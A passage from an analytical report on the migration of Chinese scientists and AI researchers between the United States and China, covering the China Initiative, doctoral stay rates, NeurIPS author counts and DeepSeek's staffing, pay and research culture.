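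Scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author seemed to benefit too. At a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a gain of about 17 per cent in the quality of these scientists' work. This is weaker evidence, because improving universities also find it easier to hire returnees. If the effects are real, the difference from Germany may be due to many Chinese departments having more to learn. German departments were at the frontier in 1933, and the scientists who remained probably knew much of what their departed colleagues knew.

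The two studies' findings partly conflict on who does well after returning. Shi and colleagues found that the recruits' advantage was in chemistry and the life sciences, which need expensive laboratories. Ru and colleagues found that returning chemists did better than similar scientists who stayed in the United States, but returning life scientists did worse. Both results could be right, because Shi and colleagues counted papers by young recruits with special grants, while Ru and colleagues measured citations to papers by returnees in general.

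### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. It also looked for university researchers who might be passing on technology. Joining Thousand Talents was legal, but hiding membership from an American funding agency could be a crime. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Nearly 90 per cent of all the Initiative's defendants were of Chinese descent, according to Kwan.

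Several of the cases against academics failed. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, of leaving Chinese connections off a grant application, then dropped the charges in January 2022 after Energy Department officials indicated that he had not needed to list them. A jury failed to agree on a verdict for Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and a judge later acquitted him. Another jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in 2022, but the trial judge threw out three of them and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

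Other convictions stood. Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher at Ohio State University, admitted lying about his Chinese funding and received a 37-month prison sentence. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his Thousand Talents contract and of tax offences. He spent two days in jail and six months under house arrest. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

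Charges of theft were more common in cases involving companies. Xiaorong You, a chemist, stole formulas for drink-can coatings from Coca-Cola and another employer to start a business in China. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, received 20 years in prison for trying to obtain jet-engine technology.

### The security argument and the reply

Supporters of the Initiative could point to these convictions and to China's recruitment terms. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that some Thousand Talents contracts required members to keep the contract secret and to give Chinese institutions rights to their inventions. American taxpayers might have paid for the same research. A funding agency cannot judge this conflict of interest if the researcher hides it, so there is a reasonable case for prosecuting deliberate lies even where nobody has stolen a secret.

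The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said his review had found no racial bias in the prosecutions and that the threat from the Chinese government was real. But he also thought the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

Critics reply that most of the academic cases were about paperwork. Academics intend to publish most of their research anyway, and before 2018 many American universities encouraged their staff to work with Chinese partners. A university or funding agency could have dealt with many of the omissions by withdrawing a grant. The government can also prosecute theft without a special programme. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors brought that case two years after the Initiative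 ended.

The more serious objection is that frightening researchers away causes the leakage the Initiative was supposed to prevent, but legally. How much the United States loses this way is uncertain. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, argue that the return of prominent scientists to China may harm the United States less than people suppose and may not even suit China. A Chinese scientist at an American university can keep colleagues in China informed about American work, and may find that harder after going home.

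### How many people the Initiative drove away

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States to measure the Initiative's effects on them. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, as the programme was ending. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* reports that 72 per cent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country, though 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Of those with federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over mistakes in forms.

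These shares are probably too high for Chinese scientists as a whole. Kwan attributes the survey to the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that campaigned against the Initiative, and frightened people had more reason to answer. Respondents also feared more than prosecutors. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent chose government investigations and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian hatred and violence.

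Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on published papers to count scientists with Chinese surnames who started their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. They counted 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. Over that period, the yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent, or from about 430 people to about 1,750.

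Departures rose by 75 per cent after the Initiative began, but they were already rising. China was also spending much more on research by then, and the pandemic disrupted plans in 2020 and 2021. The Initiative very likely added to the increase, though the count cannot show by how much.

The China Initiative also affected scientists who stayed in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, investigated grant holders with Chinese connections during the same period. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had previously collaborated with China published less in the life sciences afterwards and that their work had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost their NIH funding for several years.

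Fewer Chinese students came to the United States, too. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared ethnically Chinese students with others before and after relations between the United States and China worsened, and found that the ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. This could harm the United States more than the departures of established scientists, because most Chinese students who take a doctorate there remain.

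### The stay rate

The share of Chinese citizens still in the United States five years after receiving an American science or engineering doctorate on a temporary visa fell from 95 per cent in 2005 to 85 per cent in 2011 and 83 per cent in 2017 (National Science Board, *Five-year stay rates of foreign students on temporary visas receiving S&E doctorates*, 2019). According to NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, it rose to 88 per cent in 2021 (*Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12*, 2024) and returned to 83 per cent by 2023 (*Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain*, 2025).

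Almost all of the fall therefore came before the China Initiative. The agency also changed its data sources around 2011, so the earlier and later figures are hard to compare. Pandemic travel restrictions may have raised the 2021 figure.

American immigration rules may explain part of the earlier decline. US law limits how many green cards go to people from any one country, so Chinese graduates often wait years for one. Research published by the Cato Institute found that each year of delay was associated with a fall of 2.4 percentage points in the Chinese stay rate relative to students from other countries. The estimate controls for economic and scientific conditions in China, so the researchers doubt that better opportunities there were the main cause.

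According to Chinese statistics reported by Kwan, the number of students returning from abroad in 2019 was 82.5 per cent of the number leaving, up from 14.6 per cent in 2001. These figures cover students at every level and in every country, and they compare returns with departures in the same year. Most Chinese students who go abroad return, but only a small minority of those who earn American doctorates in science do.

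### Departures since 2022

Chinese scientists have continued to return from the United States. *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported in September that more than a dozen very prominent ones had left American posts for China so far that year. Yisu Zhou, a professor of public policy at Duke Kunshan University in China, told the magazine that President Trump's second-term science policy had sped up the departures. Cuts and uncertainty in research funding, which affect scientists of every origin, now contribute to departures along with suspicion of China.

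These prominent cases do not, however, show how many researchers have left. Xie and colleagues' data end in 2021 and Ru and colleagues' in 2022, so there are no comparable figures for the period since Trump returned to office. The share of new doctorate holders on temporary visas who planned to stay in the United States rose from 72.0 per cent in 2018 to 75.8 per cent in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. These figures cover all nationalities and mostly predate the funding cuts.

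China may also need returnees less than it once did. Udesky (2026), in *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad*, describes a study that found most of the country's elite researchers had spent their whole careers there. Returnees also face some disadvantages. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that Chinese academia still has many bureaucratic and political constraints, and that some returnees lose their international collaborators.

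### How AI may differ

Nearly all of this evidence is about science in general, and much of it is about university laboratories. Ru and colleagues did not study computer science. Xie and colleagues counted 2,621 people who left in 2021, of whom more than 1,000 were life scientists.

Industry pays AI researchers far more than universities do, so the youth branch's 500,000 yuan, about $80,000 at the time, would not attract many of them. Lee says pay packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times those at large Chinese technology companies. China may also be unable to offer AI researchers better facilities. A young chemist who returned got equipment and a large team, but China's chip shortage would leave some AI researchers with fewer resources at home.

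Fear of prosecution may also affect company researchers differently from academics. Most academic prosecutions under the China Initiative concerned what people had written in grant applications and disclosure forms, which engineers at Google or OpenAI rarely have to fill in. The professors who train those engineers do have to fill them in, and in Xie and colleagues' survey, computer science and engineering faculty were among the most likely to be afraid and to avoid federal grants. Companies also publish less than universities, so a count based on papers would miss many of the AI researchers who move between them.

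The available figures suggest that computer scientists leave the United States at about the same rate as researchers in other fields. NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) gives five-year stay rates, for all nationalities together, of 75 per cent in computing and mathematics and 73 per cent across all fields. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

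Even a few returnees can have a large effect if they teach. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, in 2000. He left Princeton for Tsinghua University in 2004, before the Thousand Talents Plan existed, and set up an institute there that gives undergraduates an elite education in computer science. He later became the first dean of Tsinghua's College of AI.

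## Where leading AI researchers train and work, 2019–2026

The best-known counts of leading AI researchers use the author lists of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about a fifth to a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo, a US think tank at the Paulson Institute, began the series by sampling 675 authors from the 2019 conference and recording where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. MacroPolo repeated the count for 2022 and closed in 2025.

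The country of a researcher's first degree stands in for the country of origin, because public profiles rarely give nationality and most people take a first degree at home. As a result, a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Berkeley counts as American, and a Malaysian with one from Tsinghua counts as Chinese. The counts therefore describe China-educated researchers, meaning people with a first degree from a university in China, and Chinese citizens only roughly.

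### From 2019 to 2025

By 2019 China had educated more of the authors than the United States had. But Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that 56 per cent of the China-educated authors were studying or working at US institutions that year, and 37 per cent at Chinese ones.

Two groups have since repeated the count for the December 2025 conference. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) took a random sample of 600 papers and traced the careers of their almost 4,000 authors. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang for the Carnegie Endowment, used AI tools to trace 10,280 authors, about 40 per cent of everyone with a paper at the conference.

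| Per cent of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, The Economist | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29 | 46 | 51 | 57 |
| First degree in the United States | 20 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Work in China | 11 | 27 | 37 | 41 |
| Work in the United States | 59 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| China-educated authors who work in China | 37 | 57 | 68 | 69 |

The 2022 column uses the Carnegie Endowment's figures, except for the American first-degree share, which is calculated from head counts in Hindustan Times. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 workplace shares at 42 per cent for the United States and 28 per cent for China, which makes little difference to the trend.

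The Economist's shares of all authors for 2025 are lower than the Carnegie Endowment's in every row, mostly by about a tenth, but the ratios between China and the United States are nearly the same. This would happen if The Economist included authors it could not trace in its total and the Carnegie Endowment left them out. In both counts, more authors work in China than in the United States, and the share of China-educated authors who work in China is almost identical.

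China gained by educating more of the authors and by keeping more of those it educated. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, either change alone would have roughly doubled the share of authors who were both educated in China and working there. Together they nearly quadrupled it, from 11 to 39 per cent. Nine of the ten universities that gave the most authors their first degrees are now Chinese, according to The Economist. Tsinghua educated 4 per cent of authors, while MIT, the leading American university, educated 1 per cent.

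### Who is missing from the author lists

These figures probably overstate China's share of the people who build frontier models. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's practice of releasing models openly may encourage researchers there to publish. Leading American researchers increasingly work at secretive labs. In the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions by AI talent, Google came first in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Google did not fall behind Peking University in ability to build AI, so the change may partly reflect how much each publishes.

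Hindustan Times notes that the sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry. This is a serious gap because companies now make nearly all the important models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies made 87 by themselves and universities made one. Ma and Yang believe the imbalance affects their results for Europe but not the direction of change in the United States and China. They may well be right about the direction, but the level is more doubtful, because a lab that stops publishing drops out of the count even if it keeps all its staff.

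The conference also grew from 9,617 authors in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, so having a paper there is less of a distinction than it was. Unlike a measure of effective research labour, the count gives a student who ran some of the experiments the same weight as the person who had the idea. This could overstate China's strength in particular, because students make up 47 per cent of its active AI researchers, compared with about 30 per cent in the West, according to figures from the data firm Digital Science cited by The Economist. Many of those students will become good researchers, but they are not yet among the few dozen people whom rival labs compete to hire.

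Staff lists show more directly who works at the leading labs. The Economist looked up 483 people OpenAI credited with work on its GPT-5 model and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers could be higher. According to a leaked list of researchers in Meta's new "superintelligence lab", half came from China. About 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from a Chinese institution, and the same share have one from an American institution. American labs depend on China-educated staff to very different extents, and nobody has a comparable figure for all of them.

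The Economist also calculates that, if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those in America two to one by 2028. The forecast is based on who writes conference papers, so it could come true without anyone changing jobs if American labs published less.

### What happens to a hundred China-educated researchers

If 100 new researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities spread out as the 2019 authors did, 56 would go to US institutions, 37 would stay in China and 7 would go elsewhere.

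In The Economist's 2025 sample, 32 per cent of authors worked at American institutions, and 35 per cent of those had a Chinese first degree, so China-educated authors in the United States made up 11.2 per cent of the sample. China-educated authors in all countries made up 51 per cent, so about 22 per cent of them (11.2 divided by 51) worked in the United States. Of a hundred China-educated authors in 2025, 22 would go to the United States, 68 would stay in China and 10 would go elsewhere.

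The Carnegie Endowment's data lead to a similar answer. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment found that this share had risen by four percentage points by 2025. At 42 per cent, about 25 of the hundred would go to the United States.

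The share among recent graduates may be below 22 per cent, because the 2025 authors include people who moved to America twenty years ago, when leaving was the usual choice. But some of the students now in China will go abroad later for a doctorate or a job, which could raise the share.

Although a smaller share of China-educated authors now work at American institutions, their number there rose from roughly 1,600 in 2022 to at least 2,900 in 2025, if the samples represent all the authors at each conference. Some of that increase only reflects the growth of the conference, but American labs have not run short of Chinese talent in absolute terms. Relative to American labs, Chinese labs have gained: they now have about three China-educated authors for every one who works in the United States, up from two for every three in 2019.

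### Keeping researchers and attracting new ones

Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the original MacroPolo count, and Sophie Zhuang examined whether the United States had kept the researchers it already had. They followed all 100 China-educated researchers in the 2019 sample who were at US institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

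Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising" in an interview that KrASIA reported. A loss of 13 people in six years is only a little over 2 per cent a year, in a period that included the China Initiative, the pandemic and long visa delays. The sample is small, so the true share of all such researchers who stayed could easily be 80 or 92 per cent, but even the lower figure would not amount to an exodus.

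But the ten who went to China did unusually well. Two founded companies, including Yang Zhilin, who started Moonshot. Two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. If researchers' contributions are as uneven as people in the field believe, the American loss may have mattered more than the small number of departures suggests.

High retention and weak recruitment can exist together because they concern different people. The 87 had already moved by 2019, and many had since found permanent posts. The falling American share comes largely from younger people who never left China. For example, a country with 1,000 foreign researchers that loses 2 per cent of them a year and takes in 100 new ones gains 80. If arrivals drop to 40, it still gains 20, and people in its labs may not notice the change. The shortage would appear years later, when the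 missing students would have become senior researchers.

This fits the finding of Flynn, Glennon and colleagues that ethnically Chinese students became less likely to enter American doctoral programmes as US–China relations worsened. Stay rates exclude foreign students who never apply, so a government that tracks only whether its existing researchers leave can miss such a decline for a long time.

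A figure from The Economist seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang. Among China-educated authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. But this group includes people who studied in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere, and people who finished their degrees after 2019 and were choosing a first job. In addition, a graduate who returns to a professorship in China keeps publishing and stays in the sample, while a classmate who joins a secretive lab such as OpenAI may drop out of it. The rise is probably real, but the 28 per cent may be too high. Founders, recruiters and researchers whom CNA interviewed in 2026 likewise did not describe a simple reversal of the earlier movement towards the United States.

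### The 89 per cent fall in the AI Index

The most widely quoted figure on migration comes from Stanford HAI. According to its 2026 report, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. The institute's own summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), also describes a fall in the number of AI scholars moving to the country.

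The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors from their visible work, such as papers, datasets and new models. The report measures mobility as net flow, the number of these people who move into a country minus the number who move out. U.S. net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, but the country still gains more of these researchers than it loses.

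If the 89 per cent also refers to net flow, as seems likely, arrivals fell by a smaller percentage. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in a year and 700 leave, for a net gain of 300. If arrivals then drop by 27 per cent to 730 and departures do not change, the net gain falls by 90 per cent to 30. Without separate figures for arrivals and departures, nobody can tell how much of the decline comes from fewer people arriving and how much from more people leaving.

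The absolute numbers are also small. Stanford HAI plots a 12-month average, and its 2025 values all match whole numbers divided by 12, so 26.0 probably means 26 people a month, or about 310 in the year. The United States has about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the same data, so a net gain of 310 is proportionally close to zero. A few hundred late updates could change it noticeably, because a move appears in the data only after the person publishes or posts something from the new address.

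Zeki also leaves out talent in China, so the AI Index cannot show how many American researchers have moved to China, and it cannot reliably show how many fewer Chinese researchers are coming to the United States. It is better evidence that the United States has become less attractive to researchers in general.

Even that loss has more than one possible cause. *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (July 2025), a report by the consultancy BCG, argued that the flow of technology workers into the United States had been falling for more than two years before the recent changes in US policy, largely because American technology firms were hiring less and people everywhere were moving less. The 2022 peak fits this account. But the report came too early to explain the steep drop over the whole of 2025, when cuts to research funding and uncertainty about visas added to the earlier causes.

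### How few foreigners work in China

China has become much better at keeping its own researchers, but there is little sign of it attracting researchers from other countries. The Carnegie Endowment reports a ratio of 30 to 1 in favor of the United States, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. According to the label on the 2022 figure, 46 China-educated researchers worked in the United States for every US-educated researcher working in China. Carnegie presents the ratio as a balance of talent flows, which could be misread as the number of researchers who move from China to the United States for each one who moves the other way.

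The ratio compares two groups of people living abroad at one time, some of whom moved decades ago. When a Chinese researcher leaves Google for Alibaba, the first group shrinks by one but the second does not grow, because it includes only people with American first degrees. The ratio is therefore useful for estimating how rarely Americans work in China, but not how many Chinese researchers go home.

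The imbalance also depends on how many people each country educates. In the 2025 sample, Hindustan Times reports, 5,903 authors had first degrees from China and 1,369 from the United States. With four times as many graduates, China would have more people abroad even if graduates of both countries were equally likely to move. Allowing for this, a China-educated author is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as a US-educated author is to work in China. The 2022 figure is about 20 times, though it rests on perhaps a dozen US-educated authors working in China. The imbalance has therefore shrunk faster than the fall from 46 to 30 suggests.

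The Carnegie Endowment reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure is the number of authors who work in a country minus the number who took their first degrees there, so it reflects many years of migration rather than movement in 2025 alone.

China and the United States differ most clearly in how many foreign-educated authors work in each. About 97 per cent of the 4,100 authors working in China also took their first degrees there. The other 120 or so make up about 3 per cent of the nearly 4,400 authors in the sample with first degrees from outside China, and some of them are probably Chinese citizens who went abroad at 18. About 2,300 authors with first degrees from outside the United States work there, roughly a quarter of all such authors in the sample.

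This is good evidence that the United States has an advantage in attracting foreign researchers, but weaker evidence that political freedom is the reason. English is the common language of research, and few foreigners can work comfortably in Chinese. American companies also pay more and have more chips. Foreign researchers would often choose San Francisco over Shenzhen even if the two countries' governments were identical.

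Comparisons with other countries also count against a simple link between democracy and talent. Among the places the Carnegie Endowment tracked, the United States keeps 89 per cent of the authors it educates and South Korea 77 per cent, but Europe keeps 60 per cent, less than China. India, a democracy, keeps only 10 per cent of its 411 authors, according to Hindustan Times. Stanford HAI's data show small net gains in 2025 for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two rich monarchies without free national elections. If their figures are also monthly, each gained 30 to 40 people over the year, or about 1 per cent of its AI authors and inventors, compared with 0.14 per cent for the United States.

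### Why more people stay in China

Sheehan and Zhuang think opportunity explains part of the change. Five or ten years ago, a Chinese graduate who wanted to work at the forefront of AI usually had to go abroad. Now several Chinese companies train frontier models, including DeepSeek, whose staff mostly trained in China, and a graduate can join one without moving abroad or working in a second language. The Carnegie Endowment also cites China's booming AI industry as a likely reason, along with American visa restrictions on Chinese graduate students in science and technology.

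The Economist spoke to early-career Chinese-born researchers who had recently moved home from America or gone back and forth. Some still thought the United States had the stronger research environment, and some complained about competition and long hours at Chinese firms. They said that plentiful jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed these drawbacks. People who have just moved to China may be reluctant to criticise its politics to a foreign journalist, so their silence about it proves little.

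The share of China-educated authors who work in China rose from 37 to 69 per cent in six years. China did not become freer in that time, so a liking for political freedom cannot explain why fewer researchers now go to America, though it may help explain why so many went in the first place. Jobs in China changed, and the United States became less welcoming. Sheehan and Zhuang describe engineers who told them that US customs officers had seized and searched their electronic devices or those of colleagues. In 2025, after members of Congress asked Purdue University in Indiana to document its researchers' links with Chinese institutions, the university withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, who had already chosen to study in the United States.

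## DeepSeek, a leading lab staffed mostly by people trained in China

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, is the strongest evidence that an authoritarian country can train its best researchers at home and keep them. Most of its researchers trained in China, and many came straight from university. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University, also in Hangzhou. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, one of the best then available, and let anyone download it.

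### The company and its models

Liang made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. Yu (2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the fund was setting up DeepSeek to pursue human-level AI while many Chinese start-ups were retreating from large models. High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only funder until 2026, so DeepSeek had no outside investors asking for a product.

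DeepSeek trained R1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, largely through trial and error, by rewarding correct answers. R1's release helped cut Nvidia's market value by about $600 billion in a day, partly because DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model R1 is built on, at about $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars for all the computing involved.

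V4 followed in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, it was the largest downloadable model at the time, and it runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek has since released smaller and cheaper versions, most recently in October. DeepSeek is still behind the American leaders. In November, Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese AI company, estimated that Anthropic was six months ahead of China's open models, in interviews covered by the Taiwanese news page *#DeepSeek 新聞* from Anue.

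DeepSeek has also had American help that doesn't show up in its staff list. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using fake accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's models as training material. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that six Chinese models, some of them DeepSeek's, contain traces that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts. So DeepSeek has had some of the advantages of a follower, as the Soviet bomb designers did. But several of its methods were new, and American labs have studied them closely.

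### What the author lists show

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, have produced the fullest account of DeepSeek's staff. They took the names on the company's main papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that profiles researchers using their publications, citations and the affiliations listed on their papers. Their first study covered five DeepSeek papers. Their update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

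| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, careers only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Of these, at least one US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had apparently never studied or worked outside China. This group included ten of the 31 people named on every paper. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China, including most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States. The 80 authors with some American affiliation were the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave, and that China now produces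 many frontier researchers who never go to the United States.

The evidence that Chinese researchers leave the United States is weak. Everyone in the sample had put their name to a DeepSeek paper, so the study was almost bound to find a strong tendency to end up in China. The Carnegie Endowment study by Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with researchers in the United States, and found that 87 of 100 were still there six years later.

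Many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, and OpenAlex also sometimes merges two researchers into one. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), a post on the OpenAlex user forum, gives the example of Miaosen Pang, whose author record seemed to include a biomedical researcher's work.

The DeepSeek data contain signs of the same fault. The 2025 study records Liang as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which does not fit what is known of his career. It cites Wang Bingxuan as someone who went to America and stayed, but Chinese reporters say he left DeepSeek for Tencent. Its list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas. One DeepSeek author supposedly spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where a climate scientist of the same name has long been a professor.

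A false merger gives an author both extra foreign affiliations and extra citations. False mergers could therefore make the authors with American ties appear the most accomplished even if DeepSeek's real returnees were no better than their colleagues, so that finding deserves little weight. Mergers would also make the staff look more international than they are. Gaps in the catalogue would make them look less so, since someone who took a master's degree in Singapore and published nothing there would appear never to have left China. The share with purely Chinese careers could be some way above or below 54 per cent.

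The lists also do not show who did the important work. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, 47 of whom labelled data or worked in business and compliance. People stay on the lists after they leave DeepSeek. Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so the 31 core authors in the update should be the same 31 people as in 2025, unless the counting rules changed. At least four of them had moved to other companies by the end of April 2026.

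### Young graduates and few managers

DeepSeek's hiring policy is better evidence of its reliance on Chinese universities. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese report from about March, says the company almost never hired experienced people until 2025, preferring new graduates and its own interns. Of 172 researchers who had worked on its first three generations of models, more than 70 per cent were under 30 and more than 70 per cent had no doctorate. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2025 Hoover study, in which the median author had 24 publications. Mistakenly merged author records would explain much of the difference.

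In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese business outlet Waves that the people behind V2, that year's model, were new graduates, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university, not mysterious geniuses, and that none had come back from overseas. He thought the top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but that the company could develop such people itself. The interview is available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Some foreign-trained researchers did join DeepSeek. One of them, Pan Zizheng, chose it over Nvidia in 2023 after finishing a doctorate, according to The Business Times' *归国者*.

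In early 2026 the research team had only two levels, Liang and everyone else. LabIndex compares it to a large academic laboratory, with more than 100 researchers and Liang as supervisor. Most people went home between six and seven, in an industry where 70-hour weeks are common. Liang believes that nobody does more than six to eight hours of good work a day, and that tired researchers waste scarce computing time on bad experiments.

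*Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) reports that Liang hopes assigned work fills at most half the day, with staff free to spend the rest as they like. His remarks come from a leaked recording, and a founder has reasons to make his company sound attractive to staff or investors. But his account agrees with what Chinese reporters have heard from people around the company.

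DeepSeek's staff could use the company's chips to work on an idea without asking permission. One of the company's best-known inventions, multi-head latent attention, shows how this freedom can produce results. Liang told Waves that a young researcher, after studying how earlier designs had developed, thought of an alternative out of personal interest. The company formed a team around the idea and spent several months making it work. A language model stores data about the text it has already processed so that it need not process everything again for each new word, and this data takes up a great deal of chip memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data, and V2 needed 93.3 per cent less memory for it than DeepSeek's previous large model.

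Researchers' freedom at DeepSeek has limits. Liang attends every team's meetings and has decided, for example, that generating images and video is not on the main path to intelligence. A researcher who disagrees would probably have to pursue it elsewhere. It is also easier to let a hundred people use chips freely than a thousand.

### Publishing, pay and the people who left

DeepSeek publishes its methods and lets anyone download its models. In the Waves interview, Liang said that open source was more a cultural matter than a commercial one, and that giving things away earns a company respect and attracts talent. Bostrom described the same recruiting motive in 2017, when American companies were the ones publishing. By 2025, a young researcher who wanted to work on a frontier model and put their name to a detailed account of it had a better chance in Hangzhou than in San Francisco.

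Some employees left DeepSeek despite the freedom and reputation it offered. The company had no outside investors and so no agreed valuation. As rival companies went public, its employees began to doubt the value of their share options. *DeepSeek无人创业* (Feng, 2026) lists the departures that followed. Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi in November 2025, Wang Bingxuan to Tencent, Ruan Chong to a self-driving company and Guo Daya, a central author of R1, to ByteDance. The V4 paper marked ten of the nearly 300 people on its research and engineering list as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026).

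Liang then raised money from investors, which he had avoided doing for three years. In June 2026 they put in more than $7.4 billion at a valuation of over $50 billion, and long-serving employees now hold valuable options. Feng reports that few people have left since. Liang also told investors that keeping the team stable was the company's greatest risk and that he would not compromise on it, which gave them a reason not to poach its staff. The timing suggests that money mattered a good deal, even to people who had chosen a lab that gave them unusual freedom.

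Those who left DeepSeek went to other employers in China, and none of the four well-known researchers is known to have joined an American lab. The Chinese AI industry therefore kept their tacit knowledge, and their moves spread it to other employers.

### How unusual DeepSeek is in China

Liang thinks most Chinese technology companies have behaved differently. He told Waves that for 30 years they had made money by applying other people's inventions, and that China's real gap with the United States was between imitation and originality. He blamed a lack of confidence and of experience in organising talented people more than a lack of capital.

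Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, made a similar point at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He thought Chinese teams reproduce an idea very quickly once someone has shown that it works, but too few people are willing to take up risky new ones. Neither man attributed this to the political system. Companies with fewer chips or impatient investors have good reason to avoid experiments that will probably fail.

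The state sometimes pays for risky research too. Zhu Song-Chun, a computer scientist, left the United States in 2020 after 28 years because Beijing's city government had invited him to set up an AI institute there. He has long been sceptical that large language models will lead to general intelligence, and the institute lets him pursue a different approach. According to The Business Times, he told a friend that China had given him resources he could never have had in America. Funding may give a scientist with an expensive and unfashionable idea more freedom to choose problems than any constitutional right does.

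### Scientific freedom without political freedom

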